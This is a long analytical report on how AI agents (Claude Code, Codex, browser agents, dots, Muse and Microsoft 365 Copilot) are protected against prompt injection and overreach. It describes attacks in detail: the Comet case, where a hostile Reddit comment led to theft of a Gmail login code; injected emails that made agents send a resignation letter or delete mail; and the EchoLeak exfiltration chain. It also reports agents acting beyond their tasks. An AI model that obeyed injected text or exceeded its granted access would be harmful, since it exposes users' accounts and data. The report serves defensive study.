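On synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent had gone too far and 99.3% of prompt-injection cases that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The second figure drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses weren't serious. Their testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system ever to provide deterministic guarantees.

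The companies' own tests aren't comparable, but Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 hidden injection scenarios ten times each in July. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer on. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks bypassed, attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop, and the test is better evidence for Codex's reviewer than for Claude Code's. The attacks were developed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has updated its reviewer since the test.

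Claude Code returns to manual approval after its automatic reviewer refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts its work after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve the exact action that was refused for one more try. That retry goes back to the reviewer model, which takes the user's approval into account but, according to OpenAI, can still refuse the action if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

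### Why research systems don't combine all three aims

Researchers have proposed other ways to give users control. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems, from 2024 to 2026, that let permissions vary between users. They checked whether each system required little effort from users, had formally structured policies, and enforced them deterministically, so the same action under the same policy always gets the same answer.

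Twelve of the 21 systems enforce policies with ordinary code. Most of the rest use a model to judge each action or to write the enforcement code. Twelve systems keep the user's effort low, usually by accepting rules in plain language or predicting what the user would want. Eleven express policies formally, for example as labels on data. Michael and Roesner conclude that no system fully achieves all three aims.

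Making rules easy for users to write makes it harder to enforce them deterministically. A user can write "don't share my medical information", but then somebody has to decide whether a pharmacy receipt counts, and if a model decides, enforcement is no longer deterministic.

The conclusion is less clear-cut than it sounds, because the paper lists one system, FORGE, under all three aims. FORGE has a model translate the user's plain-language policy into formal rules, which code then enforces. If the model misunderstands the policy, the code will enforce the wrong rule. The paper also counts Prudentia as a near miss because it prompts the user too often, which seems harsh given how rarely it did so in its own tests.

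Commercial products do better than the 21 research systems at letting users change or withdraw a permission later. Only six of the research systems clearly allow this, and two of those allow it only between sessions. None of the 21 has a proof that its enforcement code is correct.

### When users write the rules

Rules set in advance ought to reduce fatigue, because users can decide once, while they are paying attention. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August with 113 people who had no professional software background.

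Each participant supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, with no attacker involved. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the assistant had been given. The other seven went beyond those tasks, which Yan calls overreach. They included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model approved eight actions and passed ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. Participants in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

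| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Average prompts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automatic reviewer | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written by the user | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The group with its own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group asked to approve everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the automatic reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups said they felt highly in control.

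Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. In 56 cases, participants received a prompt for an action matching an example they had said, before the simulation, they would never want. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

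It isn't clear why this group approved prompts more often. Its members saw prompts only for categories they had set to "ask", so their approval rate isn't directly comparable with the others'. But that can't explain the whole result, because a larger share of all overreach also went ahead in this group, about 60% compared with 40% for people who were asked to approve every action. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that they had already made the important decisions, but the experiment didn't test this.

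The results also call for caution because no participant's real money or messages were at risk. Someone who approved $12 of travel insurance she hadn't requested may have wanted it. The four categories were so broad that participants had good reason to choose "ask", since "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride they needed. Yan also added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment, though the result was similar without them.

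In the simulation, every action involving private information was overreach, so the category wasn't too broad for a single rule. Participants could have chosen "never" without blocking any legitimate action. But they couldn't know that in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". When people can't confidently set a rule in advance, the assistant still has to prompt them.

### What a person can still catch

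Approval prompts let users act on knowledge that nobody wrote down, which neither rules nor reviewers can fully replace. A rule covers the situations its author thought of, but a user may know that an old folder holds the only copy of her wedding photos. If the agent asks before deleting the folder, she can save it. When an action can't be undone, the prompt is her last chance to stop it.

Claude Code's classifier most often erred in judging what the user had agreed to, which the user knows best. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and doesn't recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

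Approval from a user who clicks carelessly adds very little to automatic review. In Anthropic's study, auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The argument for approval prompts therefore supports asking rarely, about actions with serious consequences, and in words that let the user judge the action. A user can answer "Delete 412 photos permanently?" but may not be able to judge a line of shell code. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive accounts, purchases and messages. Codex asks the user before controlling a desktop application, even when its automatic reviewer is on. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, instead of another prompt.

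Approval prompts also require someone to be there to answer them. Cowork can run scheduled tasks while the user is asleep, and if a task reaches a tool set to "Always ask", it may wait for the user's answer or finish without using the tool. Anthropic advises against scheduling tasks that send messages, make purchases or do anything else that is hard to undo.

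## Browser agents: ChatGPT agent, Comet, Claude for Chrome and Gemini in Chrome

A browser agent works by reading web pages, clicking and typing, and its ordinary tasks include sending messages and making purchases. It can use any site the user can open, and it acts through the user's account wherever they are logged in.

In November 2025, Anthropic said browser agents are hard to defend because every page, advertisement and embedded document may carry hostile instructions, and because an agent that follows them can act on them in many ways. A logged-in browser adds to the problem because the agent keeps the user's access as it moves from one site to the next.

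### Why the separation between sites stops helping

Browsers have long enforced a same-origin policy, which prevents scripts on one site from reading the contents of another, even when both are open in the same window. If a user has her bank open in one tab and a forum in another, code planted on the forum can't read her balance.

The same-origin policy restricts the code on web pages, not the user, who can read a bank balance in one tab and type it into another. An agent has the same freedom. If it follows an instruction in a forum comment to open the bank's site, the bank receives an ordinary request from a logged-in customer, which the policy doesn't forbid. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, says that a compromised agent with no limits on where it can go is effectively a way around Site Isolation, Chrome's mechanism for keeping sites apart.

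### The Comet disclosures

Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in assistant. In July 2025, researchers at Brave found that a stranger could take control of that assistant through a comment on a web page. Brave makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent at the time.

In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe an attack in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit discussion that contained a hostile comment. Without any further action from her, the attacker obtained her email address and a one-time login code from her Gmail account, which were enough to take over her Perplexity account.

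Comet gave the page's text to the model without separating it from the user's request, and nothing limited the agent to the page it was asked to summarise. Chaikin and Sahib question whether a browser needs to open the user's email to summarise Reddit. The missing limit matters more than the missing separation, since models often misjudge where text came from even when the harness labels it.

Perplexity acknowledged the report and issued a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed. Brave published its findings a week later, then added that further tests had shown Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack. According to SQ Magazine, Perplexity later told CNET that it had patched the flaw. Chaikin and Sahib don't describe the repair, so users can't tell from their account whether Comet gained a hard limit or only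 a model that is more likely to reject malicious instructions.

That year, researchers also found that clicking a malicious link could make Comet's assistant send an attacker data from its memory, including details of the user's emails. PPC Land reports that Perplexity allegedly saw "no security impact" and marked the reports "not applicable". In October, Brave showed that hostile text invisible to the user could also reach Comet through screenshots. Willison (2025) couldn't tell from Brave's post whether the vendors had fixed the flaws it described, and remained "deeply skeptical of the browser agents category as a whole".

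A model has to be taught to ignore hidden text again for each new hiding place. A rule that an agent can't open Gmail while summarizing a page would apply whether the text was hidden in a comment or a screenshot.

### ChatGPT agent and Atlas

ChatGPT agent, one of two browser agents OpenAI offered at the end of 2025, uses a remote browser. TechRadar's *ChatGPT Agent shows that there's a whole new world* describes it as if it had its own computer, with a desktop the user can watch. The remote browser keeps the agent away from files and logins on the user's own machine, whatever the model does. It doesn't protect accounts they sign in to through that browser, and in the 2026 tests of commercial assistants, the agent opened Gmail there without asking.

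Atlas, which OpenAI launched in October 2025, is a browser in which ChatGPT can click and type in the user's session. Fortune (2025) describes two protections available at launch. In logged-out mode, ChatGPT works without the user's account credentials. Watch Mode is meant to keep the user aware and in control while the agent is on sensitive sites.

Logged-out mode is stronger than Watch Mode, because an agent without a login can't open the mailbox, however persuasive a web page is. But the user has to choose this mode, and it is useless for any task that needs an account. Watch Mode works only if the user notices a problem in time. OpenAI also designed the agent to ask before consequential actions such as buying something or sending an email. If the model decides when to ask, this protection relies on soft trust in both the model, which has to recognise the action, and the user, who has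 to judge it.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) explains how the company looks for weaknesses in its browser agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model, which improves using the results of its earlier attempts. The attacker drafts an injection, a simulator runs the agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning, and the attacker revises the draft. Outsiders don't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find attacks before they do.

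In one demonstration, this attacker placed an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like this and released it to all Atlas users. The user could not have used logged-out mode for this task, because the agent needed access to the mailbox to write the reply.

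OpenAI says in the same post that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging". Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that outside experts called the risks "a feature not a bug".

OpenAI's statement is convincing as a claim about models, and it matches the view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The statement doesn't rule out firm limits on what an agent can reach, and OpenAI's first advice to users was to limit logged-in access. The company also warned against broad requests, such as asking the agent to review all email and do whatever is needed, because they make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent.

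### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic began testing a browser extension with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes permissions that users can grant or withdraw for each website. It also says Claude is blocked from some categories of site, including financial services and pirated content. If the extension's code enforces these restrictions, they are hard limits on which sites Claude can open. They would stop a hijacked agent from opening the user's bank site, but not from misusing a mailbox the user had allowed it to enter.

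Claude also asked the user before publishing content, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Users could choose an experimental autonomous mode that kept only some safeguards for highly sensitive actions. Anthropic ran its security tests in that mode.

The main test had 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without the new safeguards, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time. In one successful attack, an email posing as a message from the security team led Claude to delete the user's emails without asking. New instructions, classifiers and other mitigations reduced the rate to 11.2%. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as form fields that people can't see, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

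Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". That seems fair for autonomous mode, where about one deliberate attack in nine still worked. Users who kept the ordinary confirmations had another chance to stop an attack, but the test didn't measure how much that helped. The 11.2% is a better guide than the 0% to how often varied attacks could succeed, because Anthropic had aimed its mitigations at the four attack types in the 0% result.

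### Gemini in Chrome

Google published its design for agent features in Chrome on 8 December 2025, before introducing them. Unlike the other products, Chrome was to limit which sites an agent could use based on the task.

Suppose the user asks Gemini to find a recipe and put the ingredients in her supermarket basket. A planning model reads the pages and proposes each step. When a step requires a new origin (roughly, a new site), a gating function decides whether that site is relevant. The design has two lists for each session: read-only origins, where Gemini can see the content, and read-writable origins, where it can also click and type. The recipe site belongs on the first list and the supermarket on the second.

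If a comment under the recipe contains an instruction to open the user's webmail, the planner may well propose doing so. The gating function doesn't see the comment, so the comment can't directly influence its decision. If the function classifies webmail as irrelevant to the shopping, Chrome blocks the agent from opening it, even if the attacker fully controls the planner.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action and no raw page content, which makes it harder to hijack. It can still approve a harmful action that looks relevant, such as putting the wrong item in the basket. Google based the design partly on the two-model pattern and CaMeL, but the critic is another Gemini model rather than ordinary code.

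Parker calls the critic an extra layer of defence. Google Cloud describes the same design in Chrome auto browse and promises that the critic instantly vetoes a hijacked agent's action. Parker's wording is more accurate, because a model may not recognise every such action.

Several of Chrome's other checks don't require a model's judgement:

- An address written by the model must be a known, public one, because an invented address can carry private data to whoever runs the site.
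- Chrome asks the user before the agent visits a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services.
- It also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password, and the model never has direct access to the password.

Purchases and messages have weaker protection, since Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before them. A classifier also scans each page for prompt injections, though Google concedes that the classifier can't catch all of them.

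The first version tracked only the read-writable list, so Chrome limited where the agent could act but didn't yet apply the planned limit on what it could read. The lists also don't distinguish between actions on the same site. If the agent may write on a webmail site to answer one message, the list alone doesn't stop it from deleting the others.

### The five products at the end of 2025

| Product | Control | Kind |
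|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Remote browser, apart from the user's computer | Hard enforcement for local files and logins |
| Atlas | Logged-out mode | Hard enforcement for accounts, if the user chooses it |
| Atlas | Watch Mode and confirmations | Soft trust |
| Comet | Repairs after Brave's reports | Mechanism undisclosed by Brave, and incomplete when retested |
| Claude for Chrome | Site permissions and blocked categories | Hard enforcement for the sites they cover |
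| Claude for Chrome | Confirmations, written instructions and classifiers | Soft trust |
| Gemini in Chrome | List of sites where the agent may act | Hard enforcement of the list, soft trust in what goes on it |
| Gemini in Chrome | Checks on addresses written by the model | Hard enforcement |
| Gemini in Chrome | Questions before sensitive sites and saved-password sign-ins | Hard enforcement of the question, soft trust in the answer |
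| Gemini in Chrome | Alignment critic, page classifier and pauses before purchases | Soft trust |

The hard limits in this table mostly concern which sites or accounts an agent can reach. Once the agent is on a permitted site, nearly all protection depends on a model or the user. Chrome had the most complete design, but it was also the newest and had the least experience with real users.

### Automatic approval and Lockdown Mode

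During 2026, Anthropic gave its agent more freedom and OpenAI gave cautious users a way to remove most of their agent's access.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced that the extension, formerly Claude for Chrome, was open to every paid plan. By default, a classifier now approves actions in place of the user, through the same mechanism as auto mode in Claude Code, but users can switch back to manual approval. Other classifiers, which Anthropic calls probes, scan web content for attacks and warn Claude when they find one. Companies on the Enterprise plan can restrict the extension to approved domains, which is a hard limit.

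According to Anthropic, the browser's automatic check has access to the latest screenshot, whereas the classifier in Claude Code doesn't receive tool results. The screenshot lets the check determine what a button does, but it may also include whatever an attacker has put on the page. Google made the opposite choice for its critic, which has less context but is less exposed to an attacker's content.

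Claude now resists attacks much better. Anthropic retired the test from the pilot period because no attack in it succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5. In a harder test, attacks from professional testers succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5, before any added safeguards. With the probes and the classifier running, none succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. These rates count only attacks that the model encountered.

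The protection available in 2025 also looks worse on the harder test. With the strongest safeguards from November 2025, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 16.7% of the time, barely less often than with no safeguards. The 0% success rates from 2026 could also rise under a still harder test.

Lockdown Mode restricts what ChatGPT can do, so it doesn't rely on recognising attacks. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. It turns off Agent Mode, live connectors and file downloads, among other features. ChatGPT can still browse, but only through stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network and an attacker can't use one to receive data.

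This removes one part of the lethal trifecta, the ability to send data out. A stored page can still contain an injection that distorts the answer. Administrators can also allow particular apps and actions in Lockdown Mode, and each may reopen a way to send data out. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode, and ChatGPT can't book a flight while it is on. The "Elevated Risk" labels that OpenAI introduced at the same time, which also appear in Atlas, inform users but don't enforce any restrictions.

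### Dots and Muse

The newest agents keep working while the user is away, so the user is a less dependable safeguard. OpenAI calls its version dots. Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps the user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Users can set custom rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts.

Since 2 December 2026, ChatGPT dots have been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) describes the process based on OpenAI's help pages. The user approves a login from a password manager. If the manager is 1Password, OpenAI says the model never sees the password. The dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears its cookies.

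This protects the password better than the account. An attacker who steers a dot that is already signed in doesn't need the password, and the user may have given her single approval days earlier. Under the recommended "Always ask" setting, the dot has to ask before it opens each new site, but that question doesn't cover what it does on a site she has already allowed.

OpenAI says users must take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, and that it designed dots to ask before a payment or booking. Those limits depend on how well the software recognises such actions on unfamiliar pages. OpenAI also says its defences against injected instructions "do not eliminate" the risk. Users can't view or delete a dot's individual memories, so someone who suspects that a hostile page added one has no direct way to check.

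Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) assumes that the agent may be under attack. Each user gets a virtual machine in the cloud, divided into two security domains. The agent, its tools and the user's working files are in an isolated container, and even full administrator rights inside it give no administrator rights over the rest of the machine. Credentials and safety services stay outside the container, and the agent never sees the real credentials.

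Everything the agent sends out must pass through a separate component called Sentinel, which the agent can't override. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel checks for an existing policy that authorises the action and prompts the user if there is none. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users can grant read and write permissions separately and limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period.

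As described, this is closer to a reference monitor than anything the five browser products enforced in 2025. How well it protects a user depends on the permissions she gives it. If Muse may only read her mail, it should at least have to ask before forwarding the contract to a stranger. If she has allowed it to send mail freely, that permission could cover the forward and let it go through. Meta's executives acknowledged that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, which would push users towards broad permissions.

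Two reports soon exposed weaknesses in the software around Muse. In September the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malicious software already running on a Mac could steal the token that Muse's Mac app uses to control the agent. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, reports that Wardle used a compromised session to find the location of a linked iPhone. The flaw came from a setting that left no boundary between the app and other programs on the same computer, and Meta removed that setting within a day. Isolating the agent doesn't help much against an intruder who can control it as its owner would.

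The second report is closer to the ordinary risk of browsing. In *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, Fadilpašić (2026) describes a chain of flaws, made public in November, that could let a single malicious web page reach a user's private conversations. Meta had said at launch that Muse would still make mistakes, and it offers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

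### Filtering requests with ceLLMate

Limiting an agent to certain sites doesn't control what it does there, and rules about clicks are hard to write because the same click can open an email or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calls this the semantic gap. In an early experiment, blocking an agent from navigating directly to a site didn't keep it out, because it could find the site through a search engine and click on the result.

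Their system, ceLLMate, instead checks the requests that the browser sends to a website's server. However the agent reaches the checkout, placing an order on Amazon ends in a particular kind of request. Each website would publish an "agent sitemap" that states what its requests do, and the site or another trusted party would supply rules for them:

| Request to Amazon | Named action | Example rule |
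|---|---|---|
| Open the cart page | ViewCart | Allow |
| Change the cart | UpdateCart | Allow |
| Submit the order | PlaceOrder | Allow if the total is at most a set amount |

Suppose the user asks an agent to buy a coffee maker on Amazon for no more than $50.

1. A model decides which websites the task needs. It sees only the user's request.
2. For each site, the model picks the smallest set of ready-made rules that permits the task, and fills in the $50 limit.
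3. The user sees the chosen rules and can change them before she confirms.
4. A browser extension checks every request against the rules and refuses requests to unrelated sites. The permissions stay fixed until the user changes them.

The first three steps rely on soft trust, but they happen before the agent opens any page, so an attacker's text can't influence them. Code then enforces the result. This is a practical way to turn a request into a permission, but the request must be clear. If it doesn't name a website, ceLLMate grants no access.

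Whether a rule does what the user intended depends on small details. A $50 limit on each order would allow two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count orders. The order total may appear only on the page, so the software has to wait for the page to update before checking the amount.

In the Comet case, summarising a Reddit discussion would have required only permission to read Reddit. The hijacked assistant would have failed to open Gmail, whatever instructions the hostile comment contained.

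Meng and colleagues tested rule selection on 209 tasks involving shopping, travel and software projects. Each of three models chose exactly the right rules at least 94% of the time in every category. The models had more trouble filling in details. On 32 shopping tasks that needed a value such as a price limit, they got both the rules and the values right between 81% and 97% of the time. Some mistakes blocked the task, and others gave the agent too much permission. The user is supposed to catch these mistakes in a confirmation dialog, which has the usual weakness of approval prompts but appears only once per task.

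To test enforcement, the researchers wrote 12 scripts that behaved like an agent already fully hijacked by an injection. The user's task was to comment on or upvote an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects, but the scripts tried to steal access tokens, delete projects or give an attacker access. The extension blocked all 12. Page navigation took 7% to 15% longer, depending on the size of the sitemap.

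This tests a boundary better than an attack success rate, because the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks. But all 12 scripts needed actions that the rules forbade. Meng and colleagues accept that ceLLMate can't prevent misuse of a permitted action. An agent allowed to comment on an issue could put a secret in the comment, and a misleading button could still lead an agent to buy the wrong coffee maker for $49.

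The inbox example has the same limitation. A rule that permits only reading would keep the contract from leaving by email. If the user also wants the assistant to send replies, the rule that allows replies may also let it send the contract to the stranger, unless a narrower rule limits the recipients. Unlike FIDES, ceLLMate doesn't track where data came from. Labeling data by origin would be difficult in a browser, because one page can mix text from the user, her colleagues and strangers.

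The design also needs websites to cooperate. The researchers wrote a sitemap for 51 GitLab actions by hand, and a site would have to update its own sitemap whenever the relevant requests changed. Meng and colleagues argue that site owners already maintain similar security settings and want to protect their customers. This is plausible for a bank or a large shop, but less so for a small site without security staff. Some sites also send updates over WebSockets, continuous connections that ceLLMate doesn't yet filter. Where a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the user has to rely on the model again.

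## Microsoft 365 Copilot: an assistant with its user's access rights

ceLLMate needs websites to describe their own requests. Microsoft doesn't have that problem with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and its other office software, because it runs both the assistant and the services that hold the mail and documents. Those services can refuse Copilot a file just as they would refuse a person.

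Limiting Copilot to its user's access rights gives companies a guarantee about what it can read, but much less assurance about what happens after it reads an email from a stranger.

### What Copilot can retrieve

When an employee asks Copilot what her company has agreed with a supplier, Copilot searches the mail, files and chats she has access to and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt. Microsoft calls this search "security trimmed", meaning it leaves out anything she couldn't open herself. If only the legal team can open the contract, the model never receives it, so no wording of her question can make the model reveal it.

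Each organisation's accounts and data belong to its own tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of an attack on Copilot, notes that only signed-in members of an organisation can query its Copilot. A stranger therefore can't simply ask it for the contract.

Administrators can narrow Copilot's access further with sensitivity labels, which mark a document as, say, confidential and can also encrypt it. Copilot can summarise an encrypted file only if the user has the right to extract its content as well as view it, so users may be able to read a file that Copilot can't summarise for them. Data-loss prevention (DLP) rules can also stop Copilot from summarising files with particular labels.

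These are hard limits, but they depend on people setting permissions and labels correctly. If somebody accidentally shares a salary spreadsheet with the whole company, Copilot can find it for any employee who asks. Microsoft also warns that Copilot Chat doesn't recognise labels on external data it reaches through plugins and connectors. According to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*, Microsoft's August 2026 guidance still lists limitations for some external data.

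The software can also fail to apply a rule without any attack. VentureBeat reported that from 21 January to mid-February 2026, Copilot Chat returned content from labelled emails that it should have left out.

### Permission to read and permission to send

Access control determines whether a user may open a document, but not who may influence what an assistant then does with it or where its contents may go. Information-flow control addresses those questions. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. An assistant allowed to read a company's records may need separate permission to process them on an outside service, because doing so discloses them to that service.

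In the inbox example, the user has permission to open both the contract and the stranger's email, so both pass Copilot's access checks. Once they are in the same prompt, those checks don't stop the email from influencing how the model uses the contract.

Microsoft says that an attacker who uses prompt injection can reach only what the user can reach. This limit is useful, but it may still leave a lot exposed. A finance director's account might include payroll records, merger plans and ten years of correspondence, none of which an outside attacker had access to before sending an email containing the injection.

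### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way for an outsider to steal data from Copilot by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The attack worked when the victim asked Copilot an ordinary work question that led it to retrieve the email, and it didn't require her to click a link.

Reddy and Gujral reconstructed the attack from public information and did not reproduce it, so some of their conclusions about Microsoft's filters are inferences. They describe failures at several stages:

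| Stage | Protection | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | A classifier looks for injected instructions | The classifier treated the email as ordinary business text |
| Copilot gathers material for an answer | Access control limits it to what the user may open | The user could open the email and the internal files, so both entered the prompt |
| Copilot writes the answer | A filter removes links to outside sites | The filter missed one form of link, which contained internal data |
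| The user's application displays the answer | The application loads content only from approved addresses | An approved Microsoft service relayed the request, including the data, to the attacker |

The answer also concealed the email's influence. At most, the user would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

Only the classifier in this table relied on a model's judgement. The link filter and the list of approved addresses were ordinary code, and they failed because they didn't cover every route by which data could leave. Anthropic's Claude Cowork had the same problem, since an attacker could send stolen files out through a permitted address.

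The more basic problem was that Copilot mixed an outsider's text with internal documents and then treated the resulting answer as safe to display. Aim Security called this an "LLM scope violation". Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack would have failed if Copilot had been designed never to use email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. A label check like the one in FIDES could have stopped the attack at a later step, by treating the image request as an outgoing message and refusing to include private data in it.

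An attacker could have obtained emails, files or other material available to the victim's Copilot. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, so customers didn't have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now removes some kinds of links and images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications.

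Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, which is reassuring because it runs the service and can examine the records. But such a leak would have been hard for a victim to notice.

A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis* explains that the research service itself would have sent out the stolen data, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might have seen nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. There was no evidence of a campaign against real victims either.

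### Microsoft's defences against injection

Microsoft (2025) described its security approach in July, the month after the EchoLeak disclosure. The approach separates probabilistic defences (soft trust) from deterministic ones (hard enforcement).

| Defence | Kind | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Probabilistic | Tell the model how to treat outside content |
| Spotlighting | Probabilistic | Marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it |
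| Prompt Shields | Probabilistic | Uses a classifier to detect injections |
| Permissions, labels and DLP rules | Deterministic | Limit the data that reaches the model |
| Blocks on known ways to leak data | Deterministic | Prevent certain images and links from carrying data out |
| User consent | Code stops the action, a person judges it | Lets Copilot draft an email but leaves the user to send it |

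Microsoft tries to design its products so that a successful injection does no harm, and says it doesn't rely on blocking every one. This is the right aim, and the consent requirement partly achieves it. In the inbox example, the stranger's email might get Copilot to draft a message with the contract attached, but the user would still have to send it. EchoLeak got around that requirement because displaying an answer didn't count as sending anything.

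The blocks on known leaks have a similar weakness, because they cover only the routes that somebody has thought of. For example, after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that Copilot could leak data through images, Microsoft blocked the technique and looked for variants.

Microsoft also researched defences beyond those in its products. More than 800 people took part in its public contest to break defences against prompt injection, and Microsoft released a dataset of over 370,000 prompts from the contest. Another project, TaskTracker, looks for injections in a model's internal activity instead of its text. Both projects may improve detection, but detection is still probabilistic. Microsoft also listed FIDES as research, not as a protection already running in Copilot.

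### What changed by late 2026

The most relevant addition lets administrators stop Copilot from basing its answers on external or untrusted emails. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) described it in August as a preview that was off by default. If the rule covers a stranger's email, any instructions in that email never reach the model, so the company doesn't have to rely on a classifier to detect them.

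This makes Copilot less useful to anyone who works mainly with outsiders. A sales team, for instance, would lose summaries of its customers' emails. The setting also doesn't cover hostile text that arrives by other routes, such as a shared document.

Redmond (2026) tested this feature in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* and found that policies took a long time to take effect. A company that turns it on in response to an attack could remain exposed for days.

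Other additions mainly address accidental disclosure. In November 2025, Microsoft began previewing a rule that stops Copilot from responding when a prompt contains sensitive data such as a credit card number. *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026), on the blog Information security and compliance, reports that DLP has since expanded to Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft product separate from Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Label-based rules still miss unlabelled sensitive files. Microsoft plans a control to keep such files and emails out of Copilot Cowork's answers and estimates a January 2027 release, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026).

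Microsoft's advice to organisations building their own assistants has also become more demanding. *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends assuming that some injections will succeed, giving agents privileges only for as long as they need them, checking whether an agent has drifted from its plan, and using information-flow control to isolate untrusted content. These recommendations don't establish which protections Copilot itself uses.

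Microsoft has also released an experimental gateway that applies information-flow rules to selected tools for company mail and Teams. When an agent that has read untrusted content tries to post in a Teams channel, the gateway looks up the channel's members and applies the same kind of reader check as FIDES. If some members aren't permitted readers, the gateway shows the user a prompt that identifies them.

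This check addresses the gap that EchoLeak exposed, but the gateway is a prototype for developers. Microsoft's announcement covers GitHub Copilot CLI and Agent Framework and doesn't mention adding these checks to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed another leak, SearchLeak, which combined prompt injection with ordinary web flaws. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) says an attacker could use a crafted link to steal emails and authentication codes. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that Varonis called the flaw critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5 because the victim had to click the link.

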